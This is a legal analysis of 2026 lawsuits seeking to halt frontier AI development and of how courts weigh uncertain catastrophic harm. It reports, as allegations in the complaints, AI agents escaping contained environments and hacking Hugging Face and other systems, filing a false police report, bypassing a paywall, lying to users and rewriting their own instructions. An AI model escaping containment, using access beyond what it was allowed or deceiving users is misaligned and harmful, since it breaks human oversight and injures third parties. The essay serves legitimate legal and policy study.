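No statute forbids a company from developing superintelligence, so the plaintiffs need some other source of illegality. One of their arguments, like one of Hunt's claims, is based on public nuisance. In California, a private person can ordinarily sue over a public nuisance only after suffering some special injury from it. The Unfair Competition Law makes violations of other laws grounds for a separate suit, which is probably why the plaintiffs made the nuisance argument under that statute. They would then have to show lost money instead of a special injury.

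The factual part of the complaint begins with past events. It alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got out of their supposedly protected environments at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI did not find out for days. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged the incident, Hugging Face published its own findings, and outside researchers examined what the agents had done. The defendants will therefore have trouble disputing that it occurred.

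The complaint also describes smaller incidents, in which agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission. One agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies say the companies later investigated thousands of such events.

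Nobody died in any of these incidents, and a judge who saw only the list might think the remedy was better security and perhaps a fine. The plaintiffs need the second part of the complaint, the executives' warnings, to connect incidents such as the attempted hack of a university library with a threat to humanity's survival. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk of SpaceX spoke of "civilization destruction". A Google DeepMind paper said that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could do harm severe enough to "permanently destroy humanity".

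Quoting the defendants is useful in practice because a company's statements are generally admissible against it, and a defendant that calls the danger speculative has to explain why its chief executive gave a numerical estimate of it. Hunt's complaint, as Judge Otake quoted it, included neither the incidents nor such an estimate.

The quotations vary in quality, though. Sam Altman's remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, before OpenAI had built anything, and he added that great companies would come first. Amodei's 25 percent covers a range of bad outcomes, not all of them fatal, and Meta could fairly object that it isn't Meta's estimate. In the most recent item, a filing for its stock market listing amended two days before the suit, Anthropic warns that harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.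 Companies list remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely the harm is. It is better evidence that the harm would be irreparable, because it suggests that the money to compensate for it would not be available.

The plaintiffs want two orders, according to EconoTimes. The first would bar the defendants from developing or deploying any system more capable than any they had on the day of the complaint. The second would stop them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

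"More capable" would be hard to enforce. A new model may write better software but worse legal briefs than the old one, and a company threatened with contempt of court is entitled to know in advance which counts. If the judge applied the first order company by company, the developer leading on November 12 would keep its lead, because the others could not legally catch up. The second order is easier to define because it concerns how a company does its research, but someone would still have to decide how much human direction makes the research no longer autonomous.

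By November 13 no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, as Bot Mutiny reported.

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's suit began as a consumer protection case about a product already in use. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed it in Highlands County on June 1, 2026, against OpenAI and Altman personally. The suit makes ten claims, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters and encouraged suicide, that minors became addicted to it, and that OpenAI advertised it as trustworthy while it gave unreliable answers.

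OpenAI moved the case to federal court on the ground that the complaint referred to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had prepared for this by stating in its complaint that it was suing exclusively under state law and cited federal statutes only to show what counts as unfair. In September the federal court sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, as reported in Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

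Less than three weeks later, on September 28, Florida asked the state judge for a temporary injunction that went well beyond the June complaint. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes a request to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails. The state also asked the judge to keep minors off ChatGPT, limit the collection of children's data, and end first-person language and other human-like features.

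The motion cites incidents involving AI agents that had occurred in between: the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that some of this happened without OpenAI's knowledge.

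Florida also argued that OpenAI had more or less consented, because its leaders had called for government controls. The state wrote in its motion that "they have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier added that if Altman meant what he had said about slowing down, he could join the request. But a company may want a rule that binds all its competitors too and still object to one that binds only itself. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri made that objection, saying the company wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

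Pusateri also said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until additional safeguards were in place, according to a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal as *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Reuters says he made the statement after Florida's filing. It does not say that the pause began then or that the lawsuit caused it, although some retellings give that impression.

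The pause could help either side. OpenAI can argue that there is no emergency while the training is stopped. Florida can answer that OpenAI paused voluntarily and may resume, and that courts do not usually drop a case because the defendant has stopped temporarily. The pause also weakens any claim that OpenAI could not tolerate an order, at least for a while. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

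### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Iowa appears to be the eighth state in the group. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes claims much like Florida's. The states accuse OpenAI of violating consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. They also allege that rogue agents hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident.

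The states want financial penalties and, according to Claims Journal, an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. That order would be narrower than the California freeze, since OpenAI could still build larger models by ordinary means. But if the nonprofits in California are right that no reliable method exists for controlling these systems, OpenAI could not meet the condition until someone invents one, so it may be as strict as a ban. Florida's condition looks more achievable because a company can buy or submit to outside guardrails, though a judge would have to decide which ones are good enough.

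Idaho went furthest in its wording, saying that the public "has suffered" irreparable harm and listing "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms. Because Idaho is enforcing its own statute in its own courts, it doesn't need to satisfy *TransUnion*, which denied damages for mere exposure to a risk. But its judges may still question whether such a threat is an injury the public has already suffered or a prediction of one.

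### An order about tomorrow's product

Plaintiffs in these lawsuits plead something that has already happened, such as a server hack or a teenager's death, which gets the case past the objection that nobody has been hurt. They then ask for an order that covers systems the defendant has not built. Florida's June complaint links past and future harm by alleging that consumers "are suffering, have suffered, and will continue to suffer" injury.

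One objection is that an injury from an existing product does not justify an order about a future one. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), after police choked Adolph Lyons unconscious during a traffic stop. The Court let him seek damages but not an injunction against future chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. Article III does not bind state judges, but they may find this reasoning persuasive when deciding how far an order should go.

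Courts often issue orders that cover future products when the defendant would otherwise repeat the same wrong, since a company that has misled people about one product may well mislead them about the next. Colgate-Palmolive advertised a shaving cream on television by pretending to shave sandpaper, which was actually loose sand on plexiglass. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld an order that also covered similar tricks in advertisements for the company's other products.

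The scope of an order therefore depends heavily on how the judge describes the wrong. If OpenAI's wrong was to exaggerate how safe ChatGPT is, the matching order would forbid exaggeration about later models but would not stop the company from building them. Florida's claims about deception and children's privacy support that order and give little support to a halt in development. If the wrong was to run agents that the company could not contain, an order requiring the company to prove containment before running stronger agents follows more naturally. Two of the five practices in the California complaint, hacking and escape, fit this second description.

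The plaintiffs have a harder case against the other practices, including self-improvement. The incidents involved agents that evaded restrictions, but a model that helps design its successor may never evade anything. The plaintiffs therefore have to argue that both kinds of failure occur because developers do not understand their systems well enough to control them, and that greater capability makes the problem worse. Irreplaceable Education Fund makes this argument when it calls today's systems "the least capable they will ever be". Hetzscholdt objects that incomplete understanding is not the same as an inability to control, since people safely use aircraft and medicines whose behavior nobody can predict perfectly.

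That comparison is fair to a point, but regulators make manufacturers test aircraft and medicines before the public uses them. The comparison therefore supports Florida's request for outside checks better than it supports leaving the developers alone. It doesn't support the freeze, which would apply even to a company that had solved the problem, until the company got the judge to lift the order.

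The incidents do help with the evidence. If the companies have to hand over a record of thousands of failures, experts could study whether failures become more frequent or more serious as models improve. The results might favor the defendants, but either way the judge would have better evidence than warnings.

### What could still defeat the suits

The first danger is removal to federal court, where Article III could apply again, but this danger is probably smaller than it looks. A defendant can remove a case that raises a federal claim, though Florida's experience suggests that careful drafting prevents this. A defendant can sometimes also remove a case because the parties are citizens of different states. A state does not count as a citizen for this purpose, so defendants cannot use this route against state attorneys general. A company sued in its home state usually cannot use it either,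 and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California.

A developer that removes a case to federal court faces another obstacle if it then argues that the plaintiff lacks federal standing. If it wins, the federal court has no jurisdiction, and under the removal statute the case "shall be remanded" to state court. The nonprofits' case would therefore return to San Francisco if the developer won with the argument that ended Hunt's first complaint.

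Federal preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, is a more serious threat in the long run. The federal court in Florida ruled out only complete preemption, a rare doctrine under which federal law occupies a field so fully that a state claim becomes a federal one. OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defense before the state judge. To win, it would have to identify a federal law that conflicts with the order Florida wants, and Claims Journal reported in November that the Trump administration had so far declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed on September 29, would be a poor substitute for such a law. It asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that it sets no mandatory timeline or sanction.

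Congress could end these suits, whatever the evidence showed, by passing an AI law that set up a federal licensing agency or forbade states to regulate model development. A federal statute had a similar effect in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). Several states had sued power companies over greenhouse gases as a public nuisance under federal common law, the small body of law that federal judges make themselves. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the Clean Air Act had displaced such claims by giving the subject to the Environmental Protection Agency. It did not decide whether nuisance claims under state law could proceed.

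The companies may also object that one state should not decide what happens in others. Florida's June complaint asked the court to stop harmful practices "in the State of Florida", but an order against new models would affect laboratories in California. The Constitution limits how far states may burden interstate commerce. However, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that a California law on pork was not invalid merely because most of its effects fell on farmers elsewhere. The objection is weaker against the nonprofits, because they sued four of the five developers where those companies are based.

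Deference to legislatures is probably the largest obstacle. California judges may decline to decide an Unfair Competition Law case that would require them to set complex economic policy, as an appeals court did in 2001 in a dispute over how a health plan paid for care. Whether five companies may build more powerful AI is a far bigger policy question. A judge could agree with the nonprofits about every incident and still conclude that the legislature should decide whether to impose a freeze. Hetzscholdt likewise distinguishes showing that a technology is dangerous from showing that the law allows a court to suspend it.

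State courts have split on public nuisance claims. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and said that nuisance law was the wrong way to address a policy problem. The California precedent is better for the nonprofits, but it dealt with a hazard that was already in people's homes, and the AI systems at issue have not been built.

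An attorney general can partly answer the complaint that judges are making policy, because the legislature passed the consumer protection act and, in most states, voters elected the person enforcing it. But this is a weak defense of a national freeze, since OpenAI's employees in San Francisco and its customers in Ohio cannot vote Uthmeier out. Legislators who banned "unfair" trade practices decades ago also probably did not mean to give anyone control over the development of AI.

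The state suits may settle before any court rules on these questions. Fortune reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media, resolved claims by nearly every state and included new safety measures. OpenAI faces similar pressure to settle. Florida's act allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and the state alleges that tens of thousands of its ChatGPT users are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 such children, the penalty could reach $200 million in Florida alone, before any other claim. A settlement could require outside testing or limits on self-improving models without a judge having to decide whether the danger from those models was imminent.

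## How likely and how near must harm be before a court forbids an activity?

A plaintiff who is entitled to sue must still persuade a judge that the danger justifies an order, which is usually harder than establishing the right to sue. A court let the Natural Resources Defense Council sue over a pesticide on the basis of a cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000, but few judges would close a factory over a risk that small. How much more the plaintiff must prove depends mainly on which court hears the case and which law the plaintiff relies on.

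### Likely, or merely possible

The leading federal case involved the same group and a more formidable opponent. The US Navy was training off southern California with a kind of sonar that, the group said, injured whales and dolphins. Lower courts had restricted the training on the theory that a plaintiff with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court found that standard too lenient. A plaintiff in federal court who wants a preliminary injunction must establish four points:

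- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm unless the judge acts now
- its hardship without the order outweighs the defendant's hardship under it
- the order would serve the public interest

*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, published by Justia, requires a plaintiff to make a clear showing that it is entitled to a preliminary injunction. The Council lost mainly on the balance of hardships between the parties and the public interest. The Court was willing to assume that the Navy's sonar would injure animals, but it gave more weight to the Navy's need to practice against enemy submarines.

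In *Winter*, the Supreme Court did not specify what probability "likely" means, and federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how strong the plaintiff's legal case must be. In *Reilly v. City of Harrisburg* (2017), the appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states held that the plaintiff's chance of winning could be below one half if it was well above negligible, but that irreparable harm had to be more likely than not. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, wrote that courts had sometimes accepted less likely harm when the plaintiff's legal case was very strong, and that she did not think the majority had rejected this practice. Lower courts have mostly read the majority as rejecting it, at least for harm.

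Courts may interpret "imminent" with some flexibility, though. In *Michigan v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2011), five states asked for the closure of shipping locks near Chicago to keep Asian carp out of Lake Michigan. The appeals court saw a "non-trivial chance" of an invasion large enough to be a public nuisance, and treated that as a sufficient likelihood of harm at that early stage of the case. It still refused to order the closure, because closing the locks would be costly and government agencies were already working to stop the fish.

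State courts can use easier tests. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. The test is easier still for a government whose legislature has authorized the injunction. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a waste site, the California Supreme Court held that if such a government has a reasonable probability of winning, courts presume that the public's harm outweighs the defendant's. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, which an AI developer facing a freeze could probably do. Florida appeals courts have also presumed irreparable harm when a government sues to protect public health and safety. These presumptions would help Florida's attorney general against OpenAI,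 but the four nonprofits suing in San Francisco probably could not use them because they are private parties.

In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when a federal statute authorizes an agency to seek an injunction, judges must still apply the usual four-part test unless Congress has clearly told them not to.

### Stopping a nuisance before it begins

*Winter* concerns temporary orders. To get a permanent one, the plaintiff must win the case by proving that the defendant is breaking some law or is about to. When nobody has been hurt and no statute forbids the activity, the plaintiff usually has to rely on anticipatory nuisance.

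English judges call the corresponding order a *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears". In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer feared that a neighbor's heap of chemical waste would poison the river his mill used. The judge required proof that the danger was imminent, that the damage would be very substantial, and that the manufacturer would be unable to protect himself if he waited until the danger arrived. The manufacturer lost because the heap would not leak for some years, careful handling might keep the liquid out of the river, and someone might find a way to make the liquid harmless before then.

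An AI developer could make almost the same argument, that researchers may learn to control a more capable system before anyone builds it. A plaintiff could answer with the judge's third condition, which resembles the last window of opportunity in the law of war. The manufacturer could watch the heap and return to court if it began to leak, but someone who waits until an AI system is clearly uncontrollable may not be able to return to court in time.

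Later English judges have been more flexible. In *Hooper v. Rogers* (1975), a track cut into a slope threatened to eventually undermine a neighbor's farmhouse. The Court of Appeal said that there was no absolute standard for how probable future injury must be, and that the aim was justice between the parties.

American courts accepted early on that a plaintiff could seek protection before harm occurred. In 1892 the Indiana Supreme Court upheld an order that kept a gas company from storing nitroglycerin near a family's home, according to PastPaperHero's *People's Gas Co. v. Tyner*, a summary for law students. Judges still act more readily against an existing nuisance because the "evil is visible," according to the Pennsylvania decision in *Eckels v. Weibley* (1911). The same passage recognizes an equal claim to protection against a future injury, as long as the injury is "reasonably certain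 to befall" the plaintiff.

*Re-Validating The Doctrine of Anticipatory Nuisance* (Smith, 2005) found that plaintiffs seldom use the doctrine because they must usually show a reasonable certainty or high probability of harm. Some states require more. West Virginia's highest court, for example, has required imminent danger and conclusive evidence. Smith found only two states, Alabama and Georgia, with statutes that let judges stop a nuisance before it exists, and both require the consequences to be reasonably certain. Smith proposed that judges weigh the size of an injury together with its probability.

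Courts have sometimes blocked projects before they were built. In 2003, the Illinois Appellate Court upheld a preliminary injunction against a planned hog farm after the trial judge found a "high probability" that it would be a nuisance. But the judge could look to existing hog farms to see how they affect their neighbors. In a later Illinois case, summarized by the Illinois State Bar Association, neighbors of a planned sand mine could proceed on allegations about round-the-clock digging and explosives because the plans permitted both. The judges rejected other allegations that stated conclusions without enough facts. Similarly, a plaintiff suing an AI developer would do better to plead what the developer's plans allow, such as training runs without human supervision, than to plead that the result will be dangerous.

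It is also unclear whether nuisance law covers AI. *On Being a Nuisance* (Goldberg 2024) ties public nuisance to intrusive interference with the use of public space. An AI agent that breaks into strangers' computers might fit that description if a judge counted the internet as public space. A model that stays on its developer's machines fits it poorly until something goes wrong.

### A landfill above a coal mine

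*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) is probably the best American precedent for stopping a catastrophe before it happens. SCA buried toxic waste in trenches at the edge of a small Illinois village, above an abandoned coal mine. The waste included cyanide, arsenic and PCBs (industrial chemicals that can damage nerves). Most of it was in steel drums, and some was in paper bags.

The trial took 104 days. A geological engineer testified that the ground would sink and crack, and that water would then carry the chemicals away. He had dug a trench across existing cracks half a mile from the site and poured green dye into a fissure about ten feet away, and the dye reached the trench within 25 minutes. Soil samples taken near the bottom of SCA's trenches were roughly ten times as permeable as the state's suggested limit. A biochemist predicted that the chemicals would explode or catch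 fire if oxygen reached them, but he could not say when, how badly, or by exactly what reaction. SCA's experts said such an explosion or fire was impossible.

The trial judge ordered SCA to close the site and to dig up and remove everything in it. The Illinois Supreme Court affirmed, holding that a substantial injury was "highly probable" and that a court need not wait for it to happen. The justices quoted with approval an older rule that a court can forbid a nuisance only if it will "necessarily result", but they applied the less demanding "highly probable" test and did not require a date for the injury.

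SCA had state permits for the landfill, and by the first day of trial it had obtained 185 more for individual types of waste. The permits did not help its defense because the state agency had relied on the company's own data, which the trial showed to be wrong. An AI developer could run into the same problem if it defends itself with a government review of test results that the developer itself supplied.

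The ruling is of limited use against an unbuilt system because some of the harm had already happened. Trucks had spilled chemicals on the main street, and residents complained of dust and of odors that burned their eyes. SCA did not dispute on appeal that this was a nuisance, so the justices could say that only the worst damage lay in the future. The chemicals that might leak came from the same drums as those that had spilled, whereas the AI agents that escaped in July 2026 are not the systems that plaintiffs fear most.

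Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but would have let the required probability of harm fall as the potential harm became graver. Under his rule, a judge could stop a potentially catastrophic activity even if disaster was less than highly probable, according to LexPlug's *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc*, a brief for law students. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, similarly advises judges to be slower to dismiss a harm as remote when the harm would be serious.

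A plaintiff who fears extinction needs Ryan's rule, but he stated it in a concurrence, which does not bind later judges. Like Sand's expected-value test for standing, the rule also needs a minimum probability of harm, because without one a plaintiff can help their case more by imagining a worse disaster than by finding better evidence.

### Asbestos in Lake Superior

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a less probable harm in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). Reserve crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and put about 67,000 tons of waste into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained fibers much like asbestos, which had killed many workers who inhaled it in factories. Nobody knew whether much smaller amounts in a town's air were dangerous, or whether drinking asbestos was harmful.

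The trial judge heard more than 100 witnesses and commissioned studies. One compared tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the lake water for at least 15 years with tissue from people in Houston, where the water had no such fibers. It found that the Duluth tissue contained virtually no fibers that could have come from Reserve. The leading court-appointed expert, Arnold Brown, said that as a scientist he could not predict any cancers, but that as a physician he wanted a known carcinogen out of the air and water. The judge ordered the plant to stop at once.

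The appeals judges agreed that Reserve had to stop polluting but not that it had to stop immediately. They found that harm was not "more likely than not" and that the danger was not imminent, but that there was a "reasonable medical concern", which justified an order on reasonable terms. They counted more than 3,000 jobs and Reserve's offer to spend $243 million on putting the waste on land and cleaning up its air emissions as reasons against closure. They also saw some merit in the union's argument that long unemployment might damage workers' health more surely than the fibers would. Reserve had to reduce its air emissions promptly but got time to find a disposal site on land. ELR's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* reports that in 1976 the same court upheld a deadline of July 7, 1977 for ending the dumping in the lake. Later extensions let the dumping continue until 1980.

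The plaintiffs in *Reserve Mining* could rely on statutes, so they did not have to prove a nuisance by the ordinary standard. Federal water law allowed action against pollution "endangering" health, and the judges read that word as covering potential harm, in contrast to a newer provision that required an "imminent and substantial endangerment". For air pollution, a Minnesota statute declared any violation of the state's pollution rules a public nuisance. Nobody has enacted a comparable statute for dangerous AI research, so a plaintiff who relies on the reasoning in *Reserve Mining* still has to find a law that the developer is breaking.

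The grace period also suited the hazard because asbestos does its damage gradually. Cancers take 20 years or more to appear, so a few more years of exposure would add little to the risk. If the danger from AI is a single event that nobody can reverse, it could happen during a grace period. Reserve also knew it could fix its problem by dumping on land. If no developer knows how to control a more capable system, giving developers time to comply is less useful.

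### Multiplying the odds by the stakes

Judge Richard Posner tried to reduce decisions of this kind to arithmetic in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hospital Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986), a commercial dispute with no risk of catastrophe. According to Quimbee's *American Hospital Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd*, a maker of surgical staplers and its exclusive distributor disagreed about whether their contract was still in force. The distributor got a preliminary injunction, and Posner's court upheld it.

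His reasoning was that a judge who rules early can make two mistakes. The judge may refuse an order to a plaintiff who later wins, or grant one against a defendant who later wins. Let P be the plaintiff's chance of winning, Hp the irreparable harm the plaintiff suffers if the judge refuses, and Hd the irreparable harm the defendant suffers if the judge grants the order. The expected cost of wrongly refusing is P × Hp, and the expected cost of wrongly granting is (1 − P) × Hd. The judge should therefore grant the order if

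P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

A plaintiff with a 30 percent chance of winning would need to face harm more than 2.3 times as great as the defendant's (0.7 ÷ 0.3). In dissent, Judge Luther Swygert objected to replacing settled legal principles with a formula.

Posner's formula treats the harm as known. If it is uncertain, the natural extension is to replace Hp with q × L, where L is the size of the loss and q is the chance that the order would prevent it. Suppose that plaintiffs want to halt a training run while their case proceeds. They have a 30 percent chance of winning, the catastrophe they fear would cost $10 trillion, and the halt would cost the developers $20 billion. The order passes if

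0.3 × q × $10 trillion > 0.7 × $20 billion.

The left side is $3 trillion × q and the right side is $14 billion, so q must exceed about 0.47 percent. US regulators value safety measures at roughly $13 million per death prevented. At that rate, a loss of $10 trillion corresponds to about 770,000 deaths, far fewer than extinction would involve.

How near the harm is still matters, because q includes only the risk that a temporary order can prevent. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over ten years, and the case will take two years. If each year's risk can be dealt with when it comes, the order reduces the risk by only 0.4 percentage points, and the formula favors refusing it. If a system trained during those two years could never be recalled, the order might reduce the risk by much more, even if the deaths would come later.

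A judge following *Winter* would refuse the order if the chance of harm were 0.47 percent. The judge would also refuse at 5 percent, even though the expected cost of wrongly refusing ($150 billion) would be more than ten times that of wrongly granting the order. A 5 percent chance of harm does not make harm "likely", and under *Winter* the size of the loss cannot make up for that. In many federal courts, a 30 percent chance of winning would be a second reason to refuse. The plaintiffs might reply that being exposed to danger is itself the harm, and that this exposure is certain, just as a person forced to play Russian roulette is harmed before pulling the trigger. The argument is reasonable, but if judges accepted it for every small risk, the requirement that harm be "likely" would have no effect.

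In an ordinary nuisance case, the plaintiffs win only if they prove that harm is highly probable. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent, they will almost certainly lose, so P is close to zero rather than 30 percent, and the formula favors refusal. P can be 0.3 while q is tiny only if the plaintiffs have a law that does not itself require probable harm, such as a consumer protection statute, or a judge who might adopt Ryan's rule.

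Even then, someone must estimate q. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds can be calculated, from uncertainty, where they cannot, and forecasts about unbuilt AI systems mostly involve uncertainty. Suppose one credible expert puts the chance at 0.01 percent and another at 10 percent. Their ordinary average is about 5 percent, which is easily high enough to justify the order. Their geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together), which many forecasters prefer for estimates this far apart, is about 0.32 percent, which is too low. The case would then depend on which average the court used, and no legal rule specifies one.

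The dollar figures are no more certain. If L is the death of eight billion people, valued at $13 million each, the threshold probability falls to about 1 in 2.2 million, and almost any suspicion of harm is enough to justify a halt. Developers can shift the result the other way with similar assumptions. If they claim a 0.4 percent chance that the halt would forfeit $5 trillion in medical advances, the estimated cost of the halt doubles.

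The formula is still useful for checking a judge's reasoning. A judge who accepts these figures for the stakes and the legal merits, and refuses the order only because catastrophe is improbable, should be willing to say that the chance of catastrophe is below half a percent. The formula also shows why cheap orders are easier to justify. An order for independent containment tests costing $200 million would need to lower the chance of the loss by only about 1 in 21,000, so people who disagree about whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent can agree on such an order.

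### An order freezing more capable models

The nonprofits in California want an order against any system more capable than those the defendants already have. They can probably show that more break-ins by AI agents are likely, and they can argue that a catastrophe would be irreparable. But under a test like *Winter*'s, they would have to show one harm that is both likely and irreparable, and money can compensate for much of the damage from a break-in. California's more flexible weighing gives them a better chance, but they still need evidence that connects the failures of current systems to future ones.

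Wilsonville's engineer could test the ground by pouring dye into it. The closest equivalent for AI would be a study of how containment failures change as models improve, and a judge could appoint a neutral expert to supervise it, as the *Reserve Mining* trial judge did. A court might exclude an expert who simply stated a probability of extinction. In *Sargon Enterprises v. USC* (2012), the California Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of an expert who estimated a small dental implant company's lost profits at up to about $1 billion by assuming it would have become a market leader. Forecasts about unbuilt AI systems, including developers' forecasts of the benefits, can also be challenged as speculative.

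The scope of the freeze is also a weakness. The Illinois justices in *Wilsonville* said that an injunction should be only as broad as the plaintiff's protection requires. They approved complete removal because they thought the location itself was unsafe and no engineering would fix it. The nonprofits would likewise have to prove that greater capability is unsafe under any precautions now available. Proof that the developers' containment is poor would support only a narrower order about containment.

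A federal injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so an order against "more capable" systems would be too vague. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to measure, but a developer could stay under it and still build a stronger system by finding better methods. Someone with technical knowledge would have to inspect the companies' work, perhaps for years. This would be burdensome, but the Illinois courts did something similar when they kept control of the Wilsonville case to supervise the digging.

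Private plaintiffs may also be unable to post the security that California requires of most people who obtain a preliminary injunction. The defendant can recover its losses from that security if the order turns out to be wrong. Four nonprofits could not guarantee anywhere near $20 billion. Public bodies are exempt in California, and a Florida judge may excuse the state, which is another reason an attorney general is a more plausible plaintiff for a temporary freeze. A permanent injunction requires no such security, but the systems the nonprofits fear might already exist by the time they won one.

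A court can forbid a defendant to train a model in another country, but it cannot bind foreign rivals, so its order may prevent only part of the risk. In the worked example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent without the freeze and still 0.7 percent with it because rivals continue. The freeze then prevents 0.3 percentage points of risk, which is below the 0.47 percent threshold even though the total risk is above it. If the rivals were far enough behind for the freeze to cut the risk to 0.5 percent, it would prevent 0.5 percentage points and the order would narrowly pass.

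Courts would give a lot of weight to the federal government's opinion on the public interest. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court deferred to naval officers who said that restrictions on sonar would leave sailors less prepared for enemy submarines. If defense officials told a judge that a freeze would hand an adversary the lead in AI, the plaintiffs would struggle to show that the freeze served the public interest. The same deference would help the plaintiffs if officials said that the developers' next systems were a threat to national security.

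## What happened when people sued to stop particle colliders and a plutonium-powered launch?

Between 1997 and 2012, people asked courts in the United States and Europe to stop a space launch and two particle colliders before they could cause a disaster. None of the suits succeeded, and most ended before a judge considered the science. They are the closest precedents for a suit over an unbuilt AI system, because the collider plaintiffs feared the end of the Earth.

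### The Cassini launch

In October 1997 NASA was about to send the Cassini probe to Saturn, powered by 72.3 pounds of plutonium-238, which can cause cancer if people inhale it. Critics feared an accident at launch or in August 1999, when Cassini would swing past Earth to gain speed and might burn up in the atmosphere. The Hawaii County Green Party and a Florida peace group sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead.

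Judge David Ezra refused to stop the launch in *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997), mainly because NEPA requires so little. NASA only had to take a "hard look" at the risks and alternatives. It had published two impact statements, and a judge could not second-guess its expertise.

Ezra also weighed the harm on each side. NASA put the chance of cancer deaths at 1 in 100,000 for a launch pad accident and 1 in a million for an accidental re-entry. A delay would cost about $1 million a day, reduce the scientific return, and leave a fueled rocket on the pad with plutonium aboard. He also held the timing against the plaintiffs, who had sued six days before the launch date although NASA had made its decision in August.

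The plaintiffs then made a more specific argument, citing a grand jury's recent indictment of people at a company that had supplied substandard parts for the rocket and the probe. NASA showed that it had already spent two years testing and replacing those parts, and Ezra again refused to stop the launch. But he wrote that if NASA had been unable to show that, "this would be a different case". Evidence of a particular defect might have persuaded him, even though general distrust of NASA's estimates had not.

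Those estimates deserved some distrust. The law professor Eric Johnson, in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), reports that NASA predicted about 5,000 deaths if Cassini burned up on its way past Earth, while outside scientists' estimates ranged from 200,000 to 40 million. With a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident, the expected number of deaths was between 0.005 and 40. NASA had put the chance of an accident caused by a software error at 3 in 1 trillion. Cassini passed Earth safely, but weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

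### The collider suits in America

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at a US Department of Energy laboratory on Long Island, was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started up in 2000, some people feared it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Walter Wagner, who had written to *Scientific American* about the collider's dangers, sued the department in federal court in California. In an affidavit supporting the suit, a retired astronomer called part of one safety study "wholly faulty". The collider began running that year anyway, and the suit led to no known ruling on the physics.

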